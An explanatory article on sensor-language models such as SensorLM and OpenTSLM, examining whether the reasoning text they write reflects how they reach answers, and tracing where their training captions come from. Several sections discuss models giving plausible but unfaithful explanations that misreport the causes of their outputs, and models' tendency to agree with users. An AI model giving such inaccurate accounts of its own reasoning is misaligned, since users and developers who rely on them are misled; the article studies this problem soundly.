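# Explanations Written by Sensor-Language Models: What They Show About the Model's Reasoning and How to Check Them

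## Sensor-language models and the explanations they write

A sensor-language model is a machine-learning system that takes in sensor recordings, such as wrist acceleration, the heart's electrical rhythm or brain waves during sleep, and produces text about them. It combines activity classifiers and large language models, which were developed separately. Activity classifiers give only a label, such as "running" or "sitting", for a stretch of movement data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write fluently about almost any subject but have performed poorly on long runs of raw measurements.

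People want to combine sensor data with language models because measurements need interpreting. *SensorLM* (Yang and Ayush, 2025) gives the example of a heart rate of 150 beats a minute, which could come from a brisk uphill run or a stressful public speech. In *Sensor2Text*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had in mind carers who may want to ask about an elderly person's day without putting a camera in the house.

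Four systems illustrate the range of sensor-language models. *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on 59.7 million hours of smartwatch data to describe a person's day in words. *SensorLLM* (Li, Deldari and colleagues, 2024), a separate system, describes rises and falls in motion data and then classifies the recording by activity. *LLaSA* (Imran, Khan and colleagues, 2024) answers free-form questions about movement, including "why" questions. *OpenTSLM* (Langer, Kaar and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of models that write out a line of reasoning before naming an activity, a sleep stage or a finding in an electrocardiogram (ECG).

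The last two produce text that reads like a reason for an answer. Whether the answer is right is a separate question from whether this text describes how the model reached it, though readers can easily take the text as such a description.

### One recording, from wrist to sentence

In an invented example, a watch records four seconds of wrist acceleration. A sensor-language model classifies the recording as "walking upstairs" with a probability of 0.80, and its explanation is that the signal has regular vertical peaks, about two a second, with a strong push-off. Real explanations take a similar form. When LLaSA was asked about a walking pattern, its response mentioned upward acceleration and steady gyroscope readings, and concluded that the person had climbed the stairs with control and balance.

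If the watch takes 50 readings a second on each of three axes, a four-second recording contains 200 readings per axis, or 600 numbers in all. Two peaks a second would mean about eight peaks in the recording.

The sensor encoder receives these numbers first and turns them into a form the language part can use. In the version of OpenTSLM whose encoder learns from scratch, the encoder cuts each axis into short patches that do not overlap. Cutting *L* readings into patches of *p* gives *N* = *L*/*p* patches, so patches of 10 readings would divide each axis of the stair recording into 20 pieces, each a fifth of a second long. The encoder converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a marker for its position, and then mixes information between patches so that each vector reflects the others around it. This process does not require any entry in a vector to stand for "peak" or "push-off".

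Encoders usually need readings on a common scale, but rescaling removes information about how forceful the movement was. OpenTSLM restores it by writing the original mean and standard deviation into the prompt as text. So if the model in the example calls a push-off "strong", that information may have come from these numbers rather than from the encoder.

Next comes the projection, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors to the length that the language model uses for words. In SensorLLM it has two layers:

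*a* = W₂ · σ(W₁*x* + b₁) + b₂

Here *x* is a vector from the encoder, the W's and b's are numbers that training adjusts, and σ is a fixed curve that lets the network do more than scale and add. The outputs are the sensor tokens, and the language model receives the encoder's information only through these tokens. Li and colleagues leave both the encoder and the language model unchanged during training, so the link between signal and words depends almost entirely on this layer.

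The language model then writes its text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Call the sensor tokens *Z*, the prompt *x* and the output tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The probability of the whole text is a product:

P(*y* | *x*, *Z*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*, *Z*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*, *Z*) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*, *Z*) × …

The probability of each token depends on the prompt, the recording and the tokens already written. OpenTSLM's training maximises the product of these probabilities on example texts, treating the words of the rationale and the answer alike. This makes the model's text resemble the example texts. No term in the formula compares the sentence about peaks with what the network computed to reach the answer "walking upstairs".

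The probability of 0.80 can arise in two ways. A model that writes its answer as text assigns a probability to the words "walking upstairs" given everything before the answer, including any reasoning. SensorLLM instead puts a separate classifier on top of the language model to output a probability for each activity.

### Four ways in for the signal

The oldest and simplest way to give a model sensor readings is to type them into the prompt as digits, without an encoder. This is feasible for the 600 numbers of the stair recording, but the token count grows quickly with longer recordings. In *By My Eyes*, Yoon, Tolera and colleagues (2024) calculated that one minute of accelerometer data at 100 readings a second comes to 18,000 numbers and about 90,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues put a day of smartwatch data, summarised minute by minute, at over 200,000 tokens. Length also hurt accuracy. When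 Yoon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to tell sine waves from sawtooth waves, its performance approached random guessing at 500 numbers. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones probably do better, though the token counts still apply.

The second route is to plot the signal and give the image to a model that accepts images. Across nine sensor tasks, Yoon and colleagues found that plots used 15.8 times fewer tokens than digits and raised average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.59. Networks trained for each task reached 0.86.

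A plot of a signal usually has words on it, so a model could write a respectable sentence about stair-climbing from a graph titled "wrist acceleration, stairs" without interpreting the curve. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models describe time series, found that seeing the plot added little to caption quality for most models. Their attention (a measure of which parts of the input a model draws on) went mainly to axis labels and titles, with little on the line itself. Attention is a disputed guide to what a model uses, but the small improvement in captions also suggests that the models made little use of the line.

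The other two routes use an encoder. In soft prompting, the language model processes the sensor tokens and the words as one sequence. A prompt might begin with some introductory text, followed by the tokens for the first axis and a phrase describing that axis, then the same for the other axes, and end with the question. LLaSA and SensorLLM both work this way, and SensorLLM adds special markers to show where each channel starts and stops. The drawback is that long recordings make long prompts.

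Cross-attention keeps the sensor vectors outside the text. Extra layers inside the language model let each position in the text look up what it needs from the recording. In OpenTSLM's version, a layer with input *h* (the current state of the text) produces

*h* + γ · softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q is computed from the text, and K and V from the sensor vectors. The softmax term, in which *d* is a scaling constant, weights each sensor vector by how well it matches the text's query. The weighted vectors are summed and added to the text's state, with γ, a gate learned in training, controlling how much is added. If γ were zero in every such layer, the recording would contribute nothing through this route, but the model would still write fluent English about wrists and stairs, so fluency is not evidence that the recording influenced the text.

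The preprint version of *OpenTSLM* (2026) allows a rough comparison of the routes on one task, sorting short accelerometer recordings into eight activities, such as walking upstairs. The score is macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averages over the activities and has a maximum of 100. After training on the task, the best model reading digits scored 60.44 and a model reading plots scored 44.01. Among models with an encoder trained from scratch, the best soft-prompting model and the best cross-attention model both scored 65.44. The underlying language models differed, so small gaps mean little. Still, digit input did much better here than its reputation would suggest.

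### Captions, reasoning traces and post-hoc rationales

A caption describes a recording, correctly or incorrectly, but does not explain why a model chose a label. One of SensorLM's training captions reads "Observed Outdoor Bike activity from minute 550 to 561". Researchers generated such captions automatically from statistics, trends and activity logs. For the stair recording, a caption might be "acceleration rises and falls eight times in four seconds".

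Readers can still mistake a caption for an explanation when it is printed next to a label, as could easily happen with SensorLLM. In the first stage of training, the model learns to describe trends in sensor data. The second stage adds a classifier, which predicts the activity label from the language model's internal state and takes no description as input. A user who saw "the data exhibited an upward trend" above "walking upstairs" would naturally take the description as the reason for the label, though nothing in the design makes the label depend on it.

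A reasoning trace comes before the answer and sets out steps that lead to it. OpenTSLM's models write a free-form rationale, then the word "Answer:", then the label. Because each token depends on the tokens before it, the rationale can affect the label. It may not, though, because the model still has access to the sensor tokens when it writes the label, and those alone could determine it.

A post-hoc rationale is text written after an answer, or written to fit an answer already given. If a model outputs "walking upstairs" and the user then types "why?", the reply cannot have caused the label. It might still describe the cause correctly, as people sometimes do when explaining a past decision.

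The order of the reasoning and the answer does not always show which kind of text one has. OpenTSLM learned from example traces that GPT-4o wrote with the correct label already given, so they were rationales for a known answer laid out as reasoning towards it. Both kinds are self-explanations, a term for any text in which a model gives reasons for its own output. The stair-climbing sentence could be either kind, and some of the tests that apply to it depend on which kind it is.

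### Plausible, grounded and faithful

Developers of these systems often present the explanations as a way to see how the model works. Imran and colleagues write that LLaSA "consistently produces interpretable, causal answers". The OpenTSLM preprint says the model's rationales offer clinicians and researchers "a transparent window into the model's reasoning". The first claim is supported mostly by scores from another language model and the preferences of human readers, and the second by a review in which cardiologists judged the rationales against the ECGs. These are reasonable ways to assess the quality of the text, but they do not examine how the model arrived at its answer.

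Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones for language models in general. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Either can hold without the other. In their example, a separate component trained on human-written explanations produces text about the model's decision. The training aims to make this text plausible, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful. They add that explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination, since a judge who sees a convincing account of a predicted reoffending risk will act on it.

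Sensor data require a third term, "grounded", which describes an explanation that the recording supports. Readers can check an explanation of a film review's rating against the review, but hardly anyone can look at 600 acceleration readings and see whether a sentence about them is true. In *TRACE-TS*, Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) criticize explanations that cite uninformative channels or describe patterns absent from the signal.

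An explanation can have any one of the three properties without the other two. In the stair example, suppose the model's answer depended on the tilt of the forearm, which an accelerometer detects through gravity and which might indicate a hand on a banister. Suppose too that the recording has only five uneven peaks. Then "regular vertical peaks, about two a second, with a strong push-off" is plausible because it fits stair climbing, but it is neither grounded nor faithful.

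A model might explain its answer that a person was on the stairs by writing that the third axis averages slightly higher in the second half of the recording than in the first. If this is true but had no influence on the answer, the explanation is merely grounded. It matches the data, but it wouldn't persuade anyone that the person was on the stairs, and it misreports why the model gave that answer.

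The odder case is an explanation that is faithful but has no support in the recording. Suppose the model picked "walking upstairs" because that option came first in the prompt's list of activities, and its explanation gives that as the reason. This is the true cause of the answer, but few readers would accept it as a reason to believe anyone was climbing. It is still the most useful of the three explanations to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

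Mixed cases are probably more common, and one is particularly hard to catch. In this case, the recording does contain the eight regular peaks that the explanation describes, but the model's answer depends on the tilt of the forearm. The explanation is plausible and its statement about the peaks is grounded, so a physiologist could count the peaks and approve it. Yet if the same person climbed the same stairs with the arm hanging loose, the label might change even though the peaks stayed the same.

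Jacovi and Goldberg hold that tests of faithfulness should not include human judgement of an explanation's quality, because that judgement measures plausibility. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any readable explanation simplifies the computation behind it and will fail in some cases. Users need to know how faithful a kind of explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs. This is difficult to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text-only models, points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and so rely on indirect tests. Those tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can differ across tasks and models.

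## Deciding what the text is claimed to explain

To test whether an explanation is right, we first have to decide what it explains. We could make four claims about the sentence on the stair recording (regular vertical peaks, about two a second, with a strong push-off). From weakest to strongest, they are: it describes the recording, it gives good reasons for the answer, it names what caused the answer, and it describes the model's internal computation. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

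### Four claims about one sentence

To check the sentence as a description, a reader needs only the recording and a way to measure it. The reader counts the peaks, checks that they are evenly spaced, and calculates the rate. Checking "strong" requires a comparison, perhaps with the same person's steps on level ground. "Push-off" is already an inference, because the watch is on the wrist, not the foot.

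A true description can still be a poor reason. People walking on level ground also take roughly two steps a second, so the peaks fit "walking" about as well as "walking upstairs". A feature is a good reason for choosing stairs over level walking to the extent that this ratio is above 1:

P(feature | upstairs) / P(feature | level walking)

As a hypothetical example, if regular peaks appear in 90% of both stair and level recordings, the ratio is 1 and the peaks do not favour stairs. If a strong push-off appears in 60% of stair recordings and 20% of level ones, the ratio is 3, so the push-off is a fairly good reason for choosing stairs. The evidence for these ratios comes from labelled recordings, or from a specialist who knows what such recordings look like, and still involves nothing from the model.

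The causal claim does need evidence from the model. A tester could flatten the peaks, leave the rest of the signal alone, and see whether the probability of 0.80 shifts more than it does after a comparable change elsewhere. If it drops to 0.75 without the peaks and to 0.30 without the forearm tilt, the explanation named a cause but left out the main one. Most readers will assume that an explanation gives the main causes, so a developer who means only "one of the causes" should say so.

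The sentence describes the internal computation only if the network represents the peak rate somewhere, derives it from the sensor tokens and uses it to reach the label. Showing this requires measuring and changing the network's internal states. The stair sentence can barely be read as a claim about computation, because it lists features but no steps. A reasoning trace reads much more like a procedure if its first step is counting the peaks and its next is comparing their rate with that of ordinary walking.

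A stronger claim can be true even when the weaker ones are false. The model that picked "walking upstairs" because it came first in the list, and said so, stated the true cause of its answer without giving a good reason for it. The more common mistake is to assume that a text that describes the data well also states the cause of the answer. The OpenTSLM preprint's "transparent window" is at least a causal claim, but the cardiologists' review could only provide evidence about the description and the reasons.

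Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, make a similar division for language models in general. They call a reasoning trace faithful only if it is sound, causally relevant and complete. They check causal relevance by replacing a statement in the reasoning with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the statement was irrelevant. A complete trace discloses all the relevant causes, but it need not match the internal computation one-to-one.

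If the definition of faithfulness includes soundness, a model that reasons badly and accurately describes that reasoning would count as unfaithful. A developer trying to fix the model would want that description, so it makes sense to judge whether the stated reasons are good separately from whether they caused the output.

### The case against taking the reasons at face value

Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as showing how the model works. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about reasoning traces, and found that 24.4% presented the traces as making their own system or dataset interpretable. This was true of 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of the 27 on autonomous vehicles. These figures are approximate, because when Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83%.

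Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write that intermediate steps improve both accuracy and interpretability. They also write the process as a formula:

T, A = M(x, C)

Here M is the model, x the prompt, C the context, T the reasoning and A the answer. M outputs both T and A, but the formula does not imply that T describes how M arrived at A.

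This is the main objection in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on text-only models by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026). They argue that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process. "Without access" is probably too strong, because in the transformer networks behind these models, each new token can draw on internal states from earlier positions, including some that led to the answer. But the explanation may not use those states, and researchers need introspection experiments to find out when it does.

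Training does not guarantee that a model's explanation cites the features the model relies on. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that developers optimise language models to produce coherent and helpful responses, and that the models also tend to agree with their users. Both make explanations more convincing. The paper cites studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. The reasons given may still be correct, since the example explanations that the model imitates may happen to cite the features it relies on.

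Asking for reasons can also change the answer. If a model writes its reasoning *r* before its answer *a*, the probability of the answer is

P(*a* | *x′*, *Z*) = Σ P(*r* | *x′*, *Z*) × P(*a* | *r*, *x′*, *Z*)

where *Z* stands for the sensor tokens, *x′* is a prompt that asks for reasoning, and the sum runs over everything the model might write. Nothing forces this to equal P(*a* | *x*, *Z*), the probability under a prompt *x* that asks only for a label. A model might answer "walking upstairs" when asked for the label alone and "walking" after writing two sentences about step rate. Those sentences might be a faithful account of the second answer, but they would not explain the first. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which a request for explanations lowered accuracy, so the effect is more than a theoretical possibility.

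Barez and colleagues add a reason based on how transformers compute. The network works along many paths at once, while text is a single sequence. To find the square root of 144, a model might retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 = 144, run something like a square-root procedure and match the question to similar ones, all in parallel. A written explanation would usually mention only one of these. They acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models.

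Parallel paths can also make their negation check give the wrong result. Suppose the peaks and the forearm tilt are each enough to produce "walking upstairs", and the model uses both. Negating the statement about peaks would leave the answer unchanged, so the peaks would wrongly appear irrelevant.

### What people get wrong about their own choices

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people can report the causes of their own decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

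Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause one like it, without consulting any memory of how they made it. The knit of a stocking seems a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table. If this is right, people's reports should be accurate whenever the real cause is also the obvious one.

An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Women read a job application in which the experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and reported how much each fact had influenced them. For ratings of intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the facts' actual effects. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Observers who never saw the application, and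 only said how such facts would affect them, were about as accurate on every rating, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is not evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

The same comparison would be useful for sensor-language models. A tester could give an ordinary language model the label "walking upstairs", without the recording, and ask what in the wrist data might have led to it. The language model would probably mention regular peaks and a push-off. If the sensor model's explanations identify the causes of its answers no better than these guesses do, there is no reason to think they draw on more than general knowledge about stairs.

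Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, challenge the conclusion of the stocking study. They note that the shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and may have followed a simple rule of preferring the current pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. With identical stockings, this rule always ends at the right-most pair. Shoppers who followed it were comparing quality, so "quality" was a true answer, and position mattered only because it set the order. Newell and Shanks say that if position counts as an unconscious influence here, then so does the day of the week when someone rents the last apartment she saw, on a Thursday. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking case, argues similarly that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself.

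More recent experiments also give more favorable results for self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Participants' correlations were 27% to 78% higher than those of observers who saw the same choices and earned a bonus for accuracy. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, which people seldom do when shopping.

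So the human evidence does not support treating all self-reports as guesswork. It is weak evidence about neural networks either way, and Barez and colleagues call part of the analogy speculative. But the dispute over the stockings shows that anyone testing a sensor model has to decide in advance how far back a cause can lie and still count. Suppose the model relies on forearm tilt because most people in its training recordings held a banister. An explanation that cites the tilt in the present recording is correct about the immediate cause, and it would be unfair to fail it for leaving out the training data.

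### Recognition before the first word

These doubts apply to any language model. A sensor-language model with an encoder raises another, because the part that writes the explanation never receives the raw signal. The encoder may already have separated stair-climbing from other activities. If so, the language part would only be naming the encoder's result, and the reasons it gives could come entirely from what it has learned about stairs.

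Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example from driving. A car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, and the written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust this text will look for the fault in the wrong place.

The argument has a mathematical form. Let X be the recording, *Z* the sensor tokens, *p* the prompt (including any statistics typed into it) and T the text. T depends on X only through *Z* and *p*, so

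I(X; T | *p*) ≤ I(X; *Z* | *p*)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, once the prompt is fixed, the text cannot carry more information about the recording than the tokens do. If a recording with eight peaks and one with five produced identical tokens and prompts, the model would have the same probability of writing "about two a second" for both, and for the five-peak recording this would be false.

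This limit may be quite loose. The stair recording, cut into patches as before, gives 60 vectors. If each vector had 128 entries, the tokens would contain 7,680 numbers, far more than the recording's 600. A small number of tokens can therefore hold a lot of detail, and the important question is which details they still hold after training.

An encoder trained only to tell activities apart could lose the number of peaks without any penalty. Training on descriptions can help, but how much depends on the design. SensorLLM learns to describe trends, but its encoder stays fixed, so the projection can pass on only what the encoder already keeps. In the version of OpenTSLM whose encoder is trained from scratch, the wording of the rationales helps shape the encoder. But GPT-4o was given the correct label when it wrote those rationales, and wherever the label alone is enough to predict the wording,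 training does little to make the encoder preserve the peaks.

An explanation can correctly describe the encoder's workings even if the tokens contain nothing about them. If the encoder usually relied on forearm tilt to recognize stairs, and the training explanations mentioned tilt, the language part could learn to cite it correctly. The women in the job-application study may have been accurate about intelligence for a similar reason. Such an explanation would be wrong for an unusual recording where the encoder relied on something else. Developers could reduce the problem by training the tokens to carry a score for how much each stretch of signal contributed to the encoder's result, which would give the language part the information it needs to name the cause in each case.

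The encoder argument therefore mostly weakens the claim about internal computation, because the text can describe steps inside the encoder only if the tokens carry some trace of them or training has taught the language part about them. It does not prove that explanations from these models are unfaithful. It also makes "the model" ambiguous, which could mean the language part or the whole system. In the driving example, "no obstacles ahead" might be faithful to what the language part received but misleading about the whole system.

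Whether recognition finishes in the encoder depends on the system. It cannot do so in a model that reads sensor data as typed digits, because that model has no encoder. For other models, a tester could train a simple classifier on the sensor tokens alone. If the classifier named activities as accurately as the full model, the language part would not be needed for recognition, though it might still affect the answer.

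### When the writing does some of the work

Barez and colleagues also describe the opposing view that written steps can be part of the computation. Models often fail at complex problems unless they write out intermediate steps. Each step becomes input for what follows, so on such problems the text is one of the causes of the answer.

This reply is probably stronger for some sensor tasks than for others. Classifiers label four seconds of stair-climbing without writing anything. But to tell whether someone slept worse this week than last, a model may have to find the awakenings, add up their lengths and compare two totals, and it could well depend on having written down the first total. Even then, as Barez and colleagues note, reasoning that influences the answer may leave out other influences. They recommend judging faithfulness task by task, which requires experiments on the written reasoning.

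Researchers disagree about how much an omission matters. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to tests that classify a reasoning trace as unfaithful because it doesn't mention a hint planted in the question. They argue that such a trace may only be incomplete, since any short text has to leave out most of a distributed computation. The distinction is sound, but an incomplete explanation can still leave out something users need. For example, a stair explanation that correctly cites the peaks but omits the tilt doesn't help users predict when the label is likely to be wrong.

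Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying from similar training cases and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation misreports how the model worked, but it still helps because a doctor can check the textbook reasons against the patient. This depends on the reader being able to check, and a carer with raw acceleration readings usually cannot. Even the doctor could not tell from the textbook reasons which future patients the model is likely to get wrong.

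### Judging explanations by what people do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues base their position on usefulness. They first argue that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, identified by Jacovi and Goldberg, that do not hold for large language models. Many of these tests remove the words that an explanation cites and check whether the prediction changes.

One assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that even a single model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input, so a single run proves little. A second assumption is that a model treats similar inputs alike only if it reasons about them similarly. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so they want testers to measure sensitivity to such small changes separately.

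The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that they contribute independently. This can fail because models can ignore the input and answer from general knowledge. For example, a model may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one has been deleted. Deleting words also produces unnatural text, which may cause a model to refuse to answer.

These are good reasons to test more carefully, but they don't show that such tests cannot work. A tester can repeat runs to account for randomness and make harmless edits to get a baseline for sensitivity. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that if the prediction stays the same after the cited features are removed, this can count as evidence against the explanation. Sensor data make part of this easier, because a tester can add a measured amount of noise to a signal, while text has no equally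 natural small change. Unnatural inputs remain a serious problem, because a recording with its peaks flattened may resemble no human movement, and the answer might change for that reason alone.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to develop better tests of faithfulness and also to measure what they call actionability, or how much an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest using self-explanations to put the output of other explanation methods into plain language, to offer arguments for a human decision-maker to weigh, and to bring several viewpoints into a group's discussion. They propose testing whether the arguments help by comparing people who see an explanation with people who do not, on accuracy, calibration, time, workload and harmful overrides of the system. For the stair model, researchers could show carers a mixture of right and wrong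 labels, with and without explanations, and count how many wrong labels they catch. The paper reports no experiments of this kind.

Its position also contains a slight tension. It describes actionability as a complement to faithfulness and holds that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", yet it recommends treating self-explanations as arguments to evaluate rather than as faithful accounts. Both can be right if they apply to different decisions. A carer who wants to know whether someone climbed the stairs can act on a true and relevant statement about the recording, whatever led the model to its label. But a developer needs to know what caused the label to judge whether the model will work for people who never touch the banister.

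## Finding out where the explanations in the training data came from

A sensor-language model learns to write text like its training examples. If a program produced the examples by putting measurements into sentences, the model learns to do something similar. If someone wrote them to justify the correct answers, the model learns to write justifications. So before testing the sentence about regular peaks and a strong push-off, it helps to find out who or what wrote the examples, and with what information.

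People wrote little of this text. *TimeCap* (Rosenblattl, Gurbanova and colleagues, 2026) compares six collections of sensor data paired with text. Only one has text written entirely by people, and it contains 5,648 questions and answers about recordings from 60 people. The text in the larger collections comes from computer rules, language models or both.

### Captions computed from the recording

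Zhang and colleagues used rules to write SensorLM's captions. Their data come from 103,643 people in 127 countries who wore Fitbit or Pixel watches in the spring of 2024. Each example covers one person's day as a grid of 26 features by 1,440 minutes, and about 2.5 million such days make up the 59.7 million hours. Each feature summarizes one minute, such as the average heart rate or number of steps. A SensorLM caption therefore could not mention the eight peaks in the stair recording, because a one-minute summary doesn't preserve the details of four seconds of movement.

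The captions have three levels. For a statistical caption, the program calculates the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of a feature and inserts them into one of 20 sentence templates. One such caption begins "Heart rate average 88.7, reaching a maximum of 134.9" and then gives the minimum and standard deviation. If the software works, these captions are accurate because their numbers are calculated directly from the data.

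For a structural caption, the program slides windows along each feature to find rises, falls, stable stretches and spikes. One such caption is "The Heart rate trend from minute 680 to 960 is decreasing." This is true under the program's definition of "trend", but the same stretch might not count as a trend under a stricter definition.

Semantic captions come instead from a record of activities and sleep periods that accompanies the signal, or from moods that the wearer logged. For example, the caption "Outdoor Bike was recorded between minute 1121 and 1133" takes both the activity and the times from that record. The program does not infer from heart rate or acceleration that someone was cycling, so any error in the record is repeated in the caption.

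SensorLM's data and captioning code are not public, so outsiders cannot check individual captions. Rosenblattl and colleagues built an open system of the same kind and used it to produce 7 million captions for 908,944 days of wearable data. Their program finds trends by fitting straight lines to the signal over windows of several sizes and keeping the lines that meet minimums for length, coverage, size of change and quality of fit. The same signal always produces the same caption, and anyone who doubts a caption can look up the rule and threshold behind it.

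Rosenblattl and colleagues also trained an OpenTSLM model on these captions. In 29 of 32 comparisons across eight tasks of predicting health outcomes, it did better than an otherwise identical model trained only on labels. Training on computed captions can therefore make a model more accurate, but this result doesn't show why the model made any particular prediction.

### What SensorLM's scores measure

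Zhang and colleagues trained SensorLM with two objectives. One is the captioning objective, which raises the probability of each caption's words given the sensor data, much as OpenTSLM's training does for rationales. The other is contrastive, meaning that it teaches the model to tell a day's own caption from the captions of other days. For day *i*, it raises

log [ exp(sim(*s*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(*s*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)/τ) ]

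where *s*ᵢ is the model's vector for the day, *v*ᵢ is its vector for the caption, and sim measures how similar two vectors are. The sum runs over the other captions *j* in a batch of 1,024 pairs. The constant τ is 0.01, which makes small differences in similarity count for a lot. A matching term does the same in the other direction, from captions to days.

Zhang and colleagues' retrieval test is essentially this exercise, run on 39,766 days of data from 975 people who were not in the training data. Given a day, SensorLM ranked the correct caption first 96.1% of the time, and given a caption, it ranked the correct day first 90.0% of the time. With only 100 candidates, it made no mistakes, while Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the right caption for 5% of days and Gemma-3-27B for 1%, the rate expected from guessing. The comparison favors SensorLM because those two general-purpose models are now old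 and received the data as a table of ten-minute averages.

A model can retrieve the right captions without being able to recognize activities. In one of the paper's experiments, a version trained only on statistical captions found the right caption among 40,000 every time. But its AUROC for identifying activities (the chance that it scores a true example above a false one) was 0.51, and guessing gives 0.50. This is probably because the captions list averages and extremes to one decimal place for many features, so the model can match a caption to its day from the numbers alone, without learning what an activity such as cycling looks like.

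Even the standard version of SensorLM, which reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the same 20 activities, identifies an activity without writing any text. It compares the vector for the day with the average vector of 30 sentences about each activity, such as "Detected a phase of Run", and chooses the closest. SensorLM's captions come from a separately trained version with a larger text-writing part. If an app displayed one of these captions next to an activity label, the caption could not have caused the label, because the two would come from different networks.

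Zhang and colleagues tested caption writing on 200 days of sensor data. SensorLM scored 0.92 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, while Gemini scored 0.86 and Gemma 0.83. On ROUGE, which counts shared words, SensorLM scored 0.40, Gemini 0.20 and Gemma 0.11. Some of SensorLM's lead probably comes from phrasing, because it was trained on captions made from the same templates as the reference captions. A caption can also score well on these measures despite a factual error. For example, one that puts a bike ride at the wrong time of day still shares most of its words with the correct caption.

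Retrieval scores compare a day of sensor data with a set of captions, and captioning scores compare generated text with reference text. Neither calculation involves a decision by the model, so one could compute both for a system that never classifies anything. The scores support the claim that SensorLM's text tends to match the data.

The training text influences what the encoder keeps, which matters for the argument that an encoder might discard the peaks. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output. The classifier's AUROC for activities was 0.76 when the encoder was trained on statistical captions and 0.95 when it was trained on semantic ones.

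### Trend descriptions and summaries of a day

SensorLLM's training text is also computed. A program marks where each axis of a motion recording rises, falls or stays steady, then fills in templates with the times, the number of trends and their total durations. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce alternative wordings for the templates, which affected the style of the descriptions but not their content. A language model's involvement in writing training text is therefore not always a problem.

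Li and colleagues asked five time-series experts to compare the descriptions with the computed trends and rate them from 1 to 5, using 20 sequences from each of five datasets. SensorLLM's average ratings ranged from 3.10 to 4.70, while those of GPT-4o, which received the readings as typed digits, ranged from 1.74 to 2.38. Because people find long sequences hard to check, none had more than 50 readings, a quarter of the length of one axis of the stair recording.

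Training on trend descriptions also improved classification. Skipping this stage lowered macro-F1 from 61.2 to 45.0 on one dataset and from 48.6 to 46.0 on another. Since the classifier never receives descriptions, the benefit must come from what the projection learned while the model was trained to write them.

In *MotionTeller*, Zhang, Pillai and colleagues (2025) used a language model for the content as well. Their system summarizes a person's day from wrist movement recorded every minute. To make the training text, they averaged the movement in each hour and gave the 24 averages to GPT-4o, along with five summaries written by hand. They then paired each GPT-4o summary with the original 1,440 readings. GPT-4o was not given a diagnosis or activity label to explain, so these summaries are captions, though fairly interpretive ones.

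The hourly averages limit what the summaries can correctly describe. Ten minutes of movement at an intensity of 600 in an otherwise still hour has the same average as a full hour at 100, so GPT-4o could not tell a short run from an hour of light activity. MotionTeller receives minute-by-minute data, but it learned from summaries that GPT-4o wrote using only the hourly averages. GPT-4o also added interpretations. In one training summary, it inferred "a structured routine" from a single day of movement, which is not enough to establish a routine.

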